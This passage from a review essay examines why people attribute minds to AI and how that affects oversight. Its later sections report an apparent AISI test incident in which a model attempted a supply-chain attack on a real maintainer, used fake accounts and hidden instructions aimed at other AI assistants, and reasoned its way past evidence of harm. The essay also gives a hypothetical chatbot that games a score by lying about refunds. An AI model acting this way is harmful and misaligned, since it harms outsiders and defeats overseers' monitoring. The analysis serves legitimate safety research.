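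The group that took Neo for a person rated its agency at 3.39, which left plenty of room for ratings to fall. A floor effect therefore cannot explain this result, though it might explain much of what Chen and colleagues found. The two experiments also used different explanations and chatbots, so a quirk of one design is less likely to have hidden a large drop.

However, Xu and colleagues measured agency mostly with statements about how Neo came across, such as "It seems like Neo has opinions". Neo had just given an opinion about the cheating friend, so a participant who knew exactly how it had produced that opinion could still agree. The explanation also began with the claim that Neo could "understand and interpret language and emotions", which weakens the test of whether learning about a mechanism makes people see less of a mind.

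We also don't know how much the explanation taught participants. Their ratings of their own understanding rose from about 15 to nearly 17 out of 20, but nobody tested whether they could explain Neo's replies. Wortham's talking robots had already led people to overestimate their understanding. More than half of the participants in the Neo study said they worked in computing or AI, so some may have learned nothing new.

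The explanation raised perceived social intelligence more among people who started with less knowledge of AI. These people had the most to learn, so if opacity makes people see minds, we might expect their ratings to fall the most. Xu and colleagues suggest that people thought more highly of the chatbot because the explanation revealed a sophisticated mechanism. Wortham and colleagues suggest the same about R5. But ratings of social intelligence are only indirect evidence about mind attribution, because someone can agree that a chatbot handles disagreement well without thinking that it understands anybody.

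Research with children has found that teaching them about a machine can make them see less of a mind in it. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by van Straten and colleagues in which eight- and nine-year-olds learned that a robot lacks human psychological capacities. The children then anthropomorphised the robot less and liked it less. This shows that children can accept what an adult says about a robot's mind, but not that learning how the robot works would have the same effect. Xu and colleagues also describe work by Druga and Ko, who found that students saw AI as less socially intelligent after programming activities. This is better support for Weizenbaum, since programming teaches people something about the mechanism. But it also shows them how often a program fails, which could lower their opinion of it by itself.

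### Using a chatbot is not understanding it

In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming published a survey of 300 US residents about whether language models are conscious. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) said the survey found that two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness, but that figure included anyone who allowed some possibility of consciousness. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported that people who used such tools more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT.

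*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, describes these people as "more familiar" with AI systems. But people can become familiar with a chatbot by using it, for example to get recipes, without learning how it produces its answers. The description therefore doesn't show that people see more of a mind in AI as they learn how it works, a finding that would count against the hypothesis.

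Practice teaches a user roughly what a chatbot will do and how to get what she wants from it. The chatbot should become more predictable and easier for her to control, while its mechanism stays about as opaque as before. If unpredictability and lack of control were the main reason people see minds in chatbots, frequent users should see less of a mind than occasional ones. Colombatto and Fleming's result therefore counts more against an explanation based on unpredictability than against one based on mechanism opacity.

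Frequent users may even understand AI less well than other people. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave 401 people a multiple-choice test about AI and asked how often they had used various AI tools in the past six months. Those who scored lower reported using the tools more. The pattern held after controlling for general knowledge and how readily people adopt new technology, so those differences probably don't fully explain it. If ChatGPT's most frequent users also know less about how it works, the hypothesis would predict their tendency to see more of a mind in it.

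But the same pattern could arise even if using a chatbot didn't change anyone's beliefs. People who already see a mind in a chatbot have more reason to keep using it. Lonely people may both use chatbots more and see more of a mind in them, as the three-factor theory would predict from their wish for company.

A later study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), makes the second of these explanations more plausible. They asked people separately how often they used ordinary chatbots, digital assistants and social AI. People who used social AI more often attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, but use of ordinary chatbots or digital assistants was not significantly related to these attributions. What people use chatbots for therefore seems to matter more than how often they use them. People who look for company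 in a machine may be readier to see a mind in it, or social AI may teach its users to treat machines as companions.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, surveyed separate national samples of US adults in late 2021 and spring 2023. People saw more of a mind in AI in the later survey. ChatGPT had come out in between, so many more people had used a chatbot, though probably few had learned how one works. AI systems had also become better at conversation, and a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had made international news by arguing that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Any of these could have changed people's answers.

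### AI researchers and the public

AI researchers know much more than other people about how language models work. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults chosen to represent the public (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They told respondents that subjective experience means perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view.

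The median researcher put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 1%, compared with 5% for the median member of the public. Weizenbaum would have expected researchers to give the lower number, but the gap is small. The public's median also helps explain Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds, because someone who sees a 5% chance that an AI system is conscious allows some possibility of it. The averages were much higher than the medians, at 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, so a minority in each group must have given quite high numbers.

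Researchers were less sceptical than the public about future AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 10%, compared with 25% for the public. If learning how machines work made people doubt that any machine could have a mind, we would expect researchers to give the higher estimate. They seem to doubt that today's systems have experiences, but to find it easier than other people do to imagine that a later system will.

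The groups also disagreed about which jobs would require subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The survey included no task for which a majority of researchers thought so. Knowing how these systems work could plausibly produce this difference. A sympathetic reply remains evidence of a mind to someone who has no other explanation for it. A researcher who knows how training on text can yield such a reply can explain it without assuming any sympathy, much as Weizenbaum's readers could explain ELIZA's question about being unhappy.

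This account is still only plausible, because people aren't randomly assigned to become AI researchers. Those who already think a machine can do a therapist's job without feeling anything may be more drawn to AI research. Researchers also work among colleagues who may find talk of conscious chatbots embarrassing. Lemoine lost his job at Google after arguing that LaMDA needed legal protection. His case also shows that technical knowledge doesn't always stop people from seeing a mind in a chatbot, though we can't infer from one engineer what most engineers think.

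Dreksler and colleagues' comparison is also limited because researchers often can't explain a particular reply either. The survey therefore compares people for whom these systems are very opaque with people for whom they are somewhat less opaque. We would expect a roughly similar, small difference in belief whether opacity makes people see a mind in AI, or professional culture has a modest effect and opacity has none.

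### Seeing AI as magical

Tully and colleagues' work is valuable because they tested what people know about AI instead of relying on what people say they know. Their theory is close to Weizenbaum's. They argue that people who know little about AI find it magical when it does something that seems to take a distinctly human quality. For example, a program that predicts how funny a joke is may seem to have a sense of humour. Someone who knows that the program could do this by matching patterns has less reason to believe that or to be amazed.

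In one study, 1,000 people took a 17-question test about AI. For each extra question they answered correctly, people rated AI as 0.13 points less magical and 0.14 points less awe-inspiring, on average. The researchers found a similar pattern in another sample of about 1,000 people, who took a different test.

This supports Weizenbaum's remark that a program's "magic crumbles away", but people can find something magical without seeing a mind in it. They may call a card trick magical because they can't work out how it's done, without believing that the cards think. "Magical" may mean little more than "unexplained", in which case it is no surprise that people who know less about AI use the word more. People who knew less also rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. Tully and colleagues used magic and awe to explain why people with less knowledge are keener to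 use AI. This leaves open whether these people also attribute more beliefs or feelings to AI.

Self-selection could also play a role. Some people don't want to know how a trick works because knowing would spoil it, and people charmed by AI may avoid explanations for the same reason. Others like to take things apart and may not have found AI magical even before they learned about it. The studies did not teach anyone about AI, so they cannot show how learning more would affect a person's sense of magic.

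Xu and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their data, people who reported more knowledge of AI attributed more agency to Neo (a correlation of 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match). But these participants only reported how well they knew terms such as "neural network", and could have overstated it. Those who claimed more knowledge also liked Neo more (0.49) and found it creepier (0.57), an odd combination that could arise if some participants chose high answers to everything. Tully and colleagues' tests had right and wrong answers, so choosing high answers would not have made anyone look knowledgeable. Tully and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about knowledge, though Xu and colleagues' outcome is closer to mind attribution.

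No randomised experiment has yet tested whether people can explain a program's replies after a lesson on how it works. A large language model would be a poor choice for this experiment because even the best teacher cannot fully explain its replies, so any lesson would remove little of its opacity. ELIZA would be a better choice because most people should be able to work out its replies from its rules after an hour's teaching, and the researchers could test whether they can. A comparison group could spend the same hour chatting with ELIZA, which would give them practice with the program without teaching them its rules.

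## Human-like behaviour and presentation as competing causes

ELIZA is much easier to explain than a large language model, but it also writes much less like a person. If people see more of a mind in a modern chatbot than in ELIZA, it may be because they can't explain the chatbot, because it seems more human, or both. A machine can seem human because of what it does, such as writing about its feelings, or because of how its makers present it, for example with a face, a name or a flattering description. Opacity can account only for the part of the difference that behaviour and presentation don't explain.

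### Which words suggest a mind

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) looked for the features of a chatbot's text that make it seem conscious. They took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers scored each passage on eight features, including fluency, empathy and logical reasoning. Then 123 people in South Korea rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage, on a scale from 1 to 5. They knew that an AI had written the passages.

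For each participant, the researchers calculated which features went with higher ratings. The features predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 participants. Self-reflection, where the model treated itself as a distinct being and commented on its inner states, raised the ratings of 39 people. Expressing its own emotions raised the ratings of 35, while recognising the user's emotions made little difference. Displaying knowledge lowered the ratings of 39.

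A participant's general knowledge of how Claude works was about the same whether she was reading a self-reflective passage or a factual one, so it can't explain why she rated one above the other. The content of the passages probably explains the difference.

Opacity could still play a part, because some passages may be easier to explain than others. A reader can explain a page of facts by supposing, rightly or wrongly, that the model looked them up. She probably has no such explanation ready for a passage in which the model seems to wonder about its own existence. Kang and colleagues did not ask participants how they thought the model had produced each passage, so self-reflection could have its effect partly because it is hard to explain.

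Unexpectedness, one of the eight features, strongly raised ratings in one of the seven groups into which the researchers sorted participants. They defined it as connecting ideas in novel ways, which is closer to originality than to unpredictability. They also judged it themselves, and a passage that surprised the three researchers may not have surprised participants.

The researchers compared passages without editing them, so an effect attributed to one feature may also have come from something that accompanied it. Self-reflective passages probably came from conversations about whether Claude was conscious, and that topic alone could have raised the ratings. Editing the self-reflection out of a reply and showing people both versions would be a better test.

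Kang and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about language models thought it more likely that Claude was conscious (a correlation of 0.34). The opacity hypothesis predicts the reverse. But the study relied on self-reported knowledge, and AI researchers, who certainly know more, gave a slightly lower estimate than the public for today's systems.

Developers can influence the cue that mattered most. Comșa notes that they usually train models in how to talk about their own consciousness, and quotes an answer in which Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, denied having a "self" behind the screen. The denial repeatedly uses the word "I" and comments on the model's inner life. A chatbot that explains at length why it isn't conscious may therefore seem more conscious than one that only provides a requested recipe.

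### Bodies and faces

According to the mere appearance hypothesis, people respond socially to a robot because it looks or moves like a human, much as an animal trained to respond to one signal also responds to similar ones. *We Do Not Anthropomorphize a Robot Based Only on Its Cover* (Dubois-Sage et al., 2023) compares this hypothesis with the three-factor theory in a review of 134 experiments.

The main evidence for the appearance hypothesis comes from experiments on whether people consider a scene from a robot's viewpoint. People did this most often for Erica, which looks very human, less often for NAO and Baxter, which have some human features, and least often for Thymio, which looks nothing like a person. But when Baxter had a face and looked to the side, people took its viewpoint no more often than when it had no face. How a robot uses its face therefore seems to matter more than whether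 it has one. Taking a robot's viewpoint is also weak evidence of seeing a mind in it, since people can work out what is in a security camera's view without thinking the camera has a mind.

Other results in the review suggest that human appearance is neither necessary nor sufficient for anthropomorphism. People anthropomorphise cars and moving shapes, and they anthropomorphise some very human-like robots less than moderately human-like ones. Children aged 4 to 11 attributed mental states to a similar degree to NAO, a humanoid robot, and Alexa, a voice assistant without a body. People can treat the same robot as an agent in one situation and as an object in another.

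Dubois-Sage and colleagues concluded that the three-factor theory fits these findings better, although it doesn't explicitly explain the effect of a robot's autonomy. This only slightly supports the opacity hypothesis, because an experiment with lonely people can favour the theory without testing opacity. Dubois-Sage and colleagues also didn't review the literature systematically. They chose the 134 experiments from 16,500 search results, and a different selection might have favoured appearance more.

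Ladak and colleagues compared 14 AI systems on experience and agency separately. On experience, the companion chatbot Replika and the humanoid robot Sophia ranked just below the robot puppy Jennie. All three either offer company or look alive. AlphaZero, which runs on a neural network and plays chess and Go better than any human, scored lower on experience than all three. It did better on agency, where it and Cicero scored higher than ChatGPT and the other two chatbots based on language models. Opacity might have raised AlphaZero's agency score, but participants had also just read that it uses advanced strategies to beat the best human players.

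The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of opacity on experience, because engineers and participants may find different machines hard to explain. Most participants probably couldn't have explained Jennie any better than AlphaZero, so the two would have been about equally opaque to them.

### Descriptions of a mind

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults that varied only what people read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the first, 254 people read one of two descriptions. One described an autonomous Corion that could turn itself on at any time and had once stopped doing maths to read about wind because a breeze had cooled the room. In the other, Corion stayed off until somebody turned it on. People rated the autonomous version's mind about 28 points higher on a scale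 from 0 to 100, a difference of 1.47 standard deviations.

In the second experiment, 256 people read that Corion either enjoyed the breeze or could not feel anything. The two groups' ratings of whether it had feelings differed by about 45 points, or 2.14 standard deviations. This effect is very large, but people who had just read that Corion had emotions were partly repeating this in their ratings.

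The first experiment is more informative on this point because its description of autonomy did not mention feelings, yet it raised ratings of Corion's capacity to feel and sense by about 30 points. In the third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, everyone read both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it could feel. Autonomy then accounted for only about 2% of the variation in those ratings that the description of feelings did not explain. People seem to infer feelings from autonomy mainly when nobody has told them whether the machine can feel.

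No version of the story explained how Corion worked, so these differences did not require a difference in mechanism opacity. Uncontrollability is harder to exclude as a cause, because an owner can't control a machine that turns itself on and abandons its task, and Pauketat and colleagues included spontaneous action in their definition of autonomy. The effect of autonomy may therefore be partly the same as the effect found earlier with gadgets outside the user's control.

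Descriptions also have some influence when people can judge the machine for themselves. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) had people talk for 15 minutes to Jackie, a character the researchers had created on Replika. Some people had first read that Jackie thinks and has a "deep mind and emotion", while others had read that it draws responses from a database without any mind behind it. The first description made people somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in tune with Jackie, but no less sceptical that Jackie could inspire or improve them.

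These outcomes concern companionship, and someone could enjoy Jackie's company without thinking that it has feelings. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave AI in general an average rating of 2.31 for its capacity to feel before the conversation, and gave Jackie 2.29 afterwards. Although the two questions were about different things, the averages don't suggest that 15 minutes of friendly conversation convinced people that the chatbot could feel.

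Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like descriptions affect trust. They asked 954 people, mostly in South Africa and the UK, to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two tutoring apps. In each pair, one description used human-like language, such as the verbs "know" or "decide", and the other avoided it. The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions to the products. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people picked the one with the human-like description in 51% of 4,985 choices. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and with so many choices the study would probably have detected an overall preference of even a few percentage points.

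The effect varied between products, which the overall figure does not show. Human-like wording helped recommender systems and personal assistants, but made people less likely to choose a legal program called Judy. The plainer wording also misled some people. One version of an assistant called Cameron was described as running on "automatic pattern matching" instead of "artificial intelligence", and a participant wrote that they would trust it with their data more than any AI, not realising that Cameron was one.

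Inie and colleagues did not measure mind attribution, so their result is compatible with the earlier finding that describing an AI model in mental terms makes it seem more aware. A person may think that a program makes its own decisions and therefore trust it less.

### Do people respond to cues whatever they believe?

Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, argues that teaching people about AI will do little to change how they respond to it. While the human mind was evolving, anything that could hold a fluent conversation was a living body that could be hurt or killed. Macrine thinks the brain therefore treats fluent, responsive language as near-certain evidence of an agent, so a user may know that a chatbot has no mind and still feel that someone is there. Weizenbaum, by contrast, expected a program's magic to crumble once people understood it.

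If this is right, designers can do more than teachers. Macrine suggests that chatbots should avoid human names, synthetic voices and phrases such as "I understand". The same language model seems less like an agent when it completes a programmer's code than when it chats under a name. Macrine cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, with 2,165 participants, in which adding a synthetic voice to a language model increased anthropomorphism. This is evidence that design matters, but an experiment would have to test both design and education to show that design matters more.

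Macrine proposes a test in which all participants learn, and confirm, that a language model is not conscious. Some then use a text-only version, while others use a version that has a voice and calls itself "I". Researchers ask both groups whether the system has a mind, and record how participants behave during the conversation, such as how much they disclose and whether they follow its advice. Macrine expects the two groups to give similar answers about the system's mind but to behave differently towards it.

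The theory would be refuted if people's behaviour followed their stated beliefs instead of the cues, or if it didn't differ between the two versions. Macrine also says the theory would need revision if lessons about AI led people to attribute fewer mental states during a fluent conversation, if long-term users came to see less agency in chatbots, or if better models did not provoke a stronger response.

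Because everyone in the proposed test gets the same briefing, it can show that cues matter when beliefs are held constant, but it is a poor way to find out whether changing beliefs would matter too. To test that, half of each group would need a different briefing, or none.

The evidence is mixed. The video on how language models predict words, described earlier, did not clearly lower people's ratings of what these models can do. This seems to support Macrine, but those ratings were stated beliefs, which the theory allows education to change. The same video did make people less likely to go along with a chatbot that contradicted itself, so a lesson can affect how people use a chatbot. That isn't direct evidence against the theory, because people can be wary of a chatbot's answers and feel its presence just as strongly. In the study by Kang and colleagues, more fluent language made the model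 seem more conscious to one group of participants and less conscious to another, which fits poorly with a theory that gives fluency such a large role.

The evolutionary part of the theory would remain uncertain even if the test succeeded. People who have only talked with other people have learned to expect a person behind fluent language, so they would respond to the same cues even without an inherited expectation. If the expectation is learned, it should be weaker in children who grow up talking to chatbots.

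### Varying the two separately

Language models are human-like and hard to explain for much the same reason. Training on an enormous amount of human writing makes them write like people, but it also produces parameters that nobody can understand by reading them. The early chatbot ELIZA differs in both respects, because it has so few rules that a person can read them all, but that also keeps it from sustaining a convincing conversation for long. If people saw more of a mind in a language model than in ELIZA, we therefore couldn't tell whether human-likeness or opacity was responsible.

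Separating the effect of human-likeness from the effect of being hard to explain requires an experiment that varies them independently. Xu and colleagues' study of the chatbot Neo comes fairly close, because it varied both the explanation and whether the introduction called Neo an "AI friend" or a chatbot. Neither change made much difference to agency ratings. But everyone read the same friendly conversations, so only the label became less human-like.

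Opacity might also strengthen the effect of human-like cues without having any effect of its own. Few people can explain how a pocket calculator works, but it does nothing that suggests feelings, so there is no cue for opacity to strengthen. When a chatbot writes that it is sorry about a user's bad day, the sentence does suggest feelings. Users who can explain the sentence in some other way can dismiss that suggestion, but others may accept it.

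A simple program that recommends soups could test this. One version would print only the name of a soup, and the other would add that it had been worrying about the user's cold. Both would choose the soup, and the remark if there was one, by the same short list of rules. Half of the people using each version would learn its rules until they could explain every line it printed. The possible accounts predict different results:

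| If this is true | Learning the rules of the plain version | Learning the rules of the chatty version |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity acts alone | People see less of a mind | People see less of a mind, by about the same amount |
| Only human-like cues matter | No change | No change |
| Opacity strengthens the cues | Little or no change | People see less of a mind |

A floor effect in the plain version could make the first account look like the third, so the researchers should measure agency as well as experience. They would also need to compare the two versions among people who had learned the rules. If people who could explain every word of the chatty version still saw more of a mind in it than in the plain one, its human-like remarks would be having an effect that opacity couldn't account for.

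The third account would also explain some of the earlier results. R5, the tracked rescue robot, looked and behaved so little like a person that people may have had little impression of a mind for an explanation to remove. Neo counts against this account, because it was very human-like and explaining it still didn't lower its agency ratings, though the explanation may have taught people too little to matter. If the account is right, opacity doesn't contribute a fixed amount to mind attribution, so researchers couldn't find its effect by subtracting the other causes. The effect would be close to zero for a calculator and could be large for a chatbot that says it has been worrying about someone's cold.

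## What the misreading does to human oversight

To oversee an AI system, people have to notice when it does something wrong, explain why and correct it. Suppose an online shop's refund chatbot starts refusing customers who are entitled to refunds. A customer may notice first, but she sees only her own conversation and can only argue or complain. The shop's staff can compare thousands of conversations, change the chatbot's instructions or switch it off. Evaluators, who test AI systems for developers or governments, can repeat a request with one detail changed. A regulator may never see a conversation, but can order the company to change the system or withdraw it.

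A customer who decides that the chatbot is mean does little harm, but if the staff or the regulator decide the same, they may correct the wrong thing or hold the wrong party responsible.

### Who gets the blame

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, expected that people who see a human-like mind in an AI system would blame it more when it does something immoral, and blame the people involved less. The paper reports one correlational study, which used scenarios inspired by real events, and two experiments. In these studies, the more mind people saw in the AI, the more likely they were to blame it. Joo leaves open whether the company then gets less blame.

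A drop in blame for the company matters more for oversight than a rise in blame for its machine. People can blame a dog for biting and still blame its owner just as much for letting it off the lead. If customers blame the chatbot more but the shop no less, the shop has as much reason as before to fix it. So far, there is little evidence that blame moves from companies to their machines. For example, Hindennach and colleagues' estimate of such an effect was also compatible with no effect.

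*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that Kim and Hinds published in 2006. People gave a robot more of the blame or credit for a task if it behaved autonomously, even when the autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the result. The robot also explained its behaviour to some participants. These explanations reduced how much people blamed the other participants but not how much they blamed the robot, so making the robot more transparent did not move blame back to humans.

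In their own experiment, Kawai and colleagues made it unclear who was at fault. They had 48 people in Japan play a ten-round game for money against a woman, a small robot and a computer. In each round, each player either asked for more money or gave way to the other. A player who asked while the other gave way earned 100 yen, and the one who gave way earned 20. If both asked, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither earned anything. Every opponent asked six times and gave way four times, in random order. Someone who always asked would have earned 340 yen, well short of the 500 that the researchers had falsely given as the average.

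Participants then rated how much they and their opponent had each caused the disappointing result, and how responsible each was for it. People who thought the robot had more agency saw it as less of a cause, relative to themselves, while those who thought it had more experience held it more responsible. Neither link appeared with the computer.

The result for agency seems to conflict with the study by van der Woerdt and Haselager, where people who saw more agency in a robot also tended to blame it more for failing. But that robot had plainly failed, whereas here people had to work out whose fault it was. They may have found it hard to believe that a clever robot had played badly. Operators often have to work out who is at fault too. If the refund chatbot seems clever, staff may assume that they wrote its instructions badly and never check whether it is misreading the orders.

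This is a correlation in a small group of people in their twenties, and the researchers dropped paths from their statistical model to make it fit better, so the pattern needs replication. The researchers also misled the participants by telling them that the robot could base its decisions on their facial expressions, when its choices were random.

### Trusting intelligence, distrusting feelings

Oversight also suffers if people accept what a system tells them without checking. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming studied this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental capacities and then make decisions they could revise after seeing its advice.

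People who attributed more intelligence to the model, meaning capacities such as reasoning and planning, took its advice much more, while people who attributed more experience to it took its advice less. A single score for mind attribution could have hidden both results because they point in opposite directions. For consciousness in particular, the researchers found strong evidence against a positive link between attributing it to the model and taking the model's advice.

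The pattern makes sense if people think feelings impair judgement, or if a model that seems emotional seems less like a reliable machine. Hüholt (2026) reports a similar result in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*. Her participants saw more of a mind in ChatGPT when it did human-like tasks than when it did computer-like ones, but trusted it less.

Neither result shows that seeing intelligence in a chatbot makes people rely on it too much. Taking advice is a mistake only if the advice is worse than the person's own judgement. Colombatto and colleagues also measured attributions without changing them, so people already inclined to trust the model may have rated it as more intelligent for that reason.

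Hüholt's work also gives reason to take this reverse direction seriously. In two experiments, 5,639 participants could decide about a charitable donation themselves or delegate the decision to an AI system or another person. They were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person, and those who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had chosen an AI. When the donation was real, participants also adjusted their beliefs about the AI's capability in a self-serving way. A manager who has handed refunds over to a chatbot has a similar motive to think well of its judgement.

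### When a fault looks like a choice

Suppose the refund chatbot misreads some dates. The shop writes 3 April as 03/04, and the chatbot reads this as 4 March, which puts the purchase outside the 30-day limit. It cannot misread 25/04 this way, because there is no 25th month, so a customer who bought the same coat on 25 April gets her money back. The staff don't know about the date problem, so the refusals look arbitrary to them. They conclude that the chatbot has become stingy and instruct it to be more generous. It then grants more refunds, including to people who bought their coats too long ago, but it still misreads dates.

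The staff noticed the problem and corrected something, but stopped looking for the cause once they had an explanation that satisfied them. The three-factor theory gives a reason to expect this, since describing a machine in human terms can satisfy the wish to understand it.

No study covered here has measured whether operators actually stop looking. To test this, researchers could give professional operators a set of conversations that contains the date fault. They would describe the chatbot to half the operators as "deciding" and "judging" and to the other half as "comparing dates with a limit", then count how many in each group find the fault. The second description would have to avoid giving the fault away, so it could list several things the chatbot compares.

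The staff can also infer little from their confusion about whether the chatbot made a choice, since, as in the earlier probability example, people fail to explain most mindless machines too. The pattern of refusals was the clue, because a stingy chatbot would refuse on any date, while one that misreads dates would refuse only on days whose number could also be a month.

### When a goal looks like a glitch

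The opposite mistake is as serious. Suppose the shop trained its chatbot on a score that rises when a conversation ends quickly, and the chatbot tells some customers their refund is on its way when nobody has issued one. An engineer who insists the chatbot is only a program may call this a glitch and block the sentence "Your refund is on its way". The chatbot then tells customers a colleague will call them, but nobody calls, and these conversations end quickly too.

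The engineer is right that the chatbot is a program, but she wrongly expects the fault to stay in one place. If somebody had told her that the chatbot was "trying to close conversations", she could have predicted that it would find another way to close them. Dennett makes this point with a stockbroker, whose order has the same effect on the market whichever movements he makes to place it. Words such as "trying" and "wants" identify an outcome that a system reaches by different routes, so they are useful when blocking one route leads it to take another.

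An operator can use these words without believing that the chatbot feels anything, or even that it has a goal in the way people do, so long as the prediction holds. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* warns that mistaken attributions can lead people to trust or empathise with AI systems when they shouldn't, but also advises against ruling out every attribution in advance. In practice, an overseer needs to ask what a particular attribution helps her predict that "it's a glitch" doesn't.

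### Testing a claim about intentions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, faced this question in 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked the company's language model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

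In the most serious run, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the real target might install. It submitted the code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Perhaps it was mistaken about where it was, or perhaps it would have continued the task whoever got hurt. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reported that in August AISI could not yet tell to what extent the model had mistaken the situation for a fictional test.

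The two readings lead to different predictions. If the model attacked because it lacked information, giving it that information should stop it from attacking. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's attempt to test this, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

During long tasks, a language model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then resumed the task for up to 50 turns. This time a second program without internet access made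 up the results of the model's actions, so the model could not harm anyone. The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task with 16 added facts, it went on preparing or carrying out the attack in all 25 replays, so lack of information can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still did so in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%, but it is clearly much lower than without the prohibition.

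Telling the model the facts did not stop it from attacking, but telling it not to attack usually did. An operator also can't reliably predict whether a model will take an action by asking it whether the action is harmful. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three.

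The replay result has another possible explanation. The edited summary still described an attack in progress, so the model's notes contradicted one another, and it may have continued mainly because they described a plan. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers wrote 100 simulated exercises that began with a summary of failed attempts at the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the other six models.

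When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, the reasons it gave in writing were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. In the same situation, the reasons Anthropic's Opus 5 gave were mostly the harm or the limits of the task. Evaluators could test whether these reasons are accurate by removing the obstacles. If they are accurate, Mythos 5 should attack more often and Opus 5 about as often as before.

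### An intention word made checkable

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", which for a person would mean believing something because it is convenient. They tie the term to behavior they could count. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the arguments supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. In replays with all 16 facts added, the model also became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, though it had found no good evidence for this.

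The maintainer was in fact real, so bad arguments that he was real would have been easier to overlook because their conclusion was true. This makes the one-sided pattern of errors weaker evidence that the model's reasoning favours whatever lets it finish the task. The researchers could repeat the questions with a maintainer who really was part of the exercise. A model that is merely poor at telling the difference should then sometimes produce bad arguments that he is real, while a model whose reasoning favours finishing the task should not.

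Anthropic defined its terms similarly when it investigated other incidents. "Biased reasoning" meant a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the model was on the real internet, and "recklessness" meant a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. "Willingness" still refers to a mental state, but an evaluator can count how often a model takes such actions.

The incident also shows why an overseer shouldn't simply accept a model's own account. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's automated monitor would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound justified. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation.

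The replays are limited evidence because they all concern cybersecurity and another language model sorted the results. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less, but they were also much quicker to recognise that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had become safer.

### Do researchers see too much intention?

A year earlier, other AISI researchers had warned against seeing intentions in AI too readily. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took this as a new phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted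 everything another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, doesn't define what would count as scheming, and describes its results in mental language that the results don't support. In one widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him so that he would solve a test meant to keep bots out, but a researcher had suggested the website and operated it for the model. In another study, models "hacked" a chess game, but the definition of hacking included making an unexpected move, which could be a bad one.

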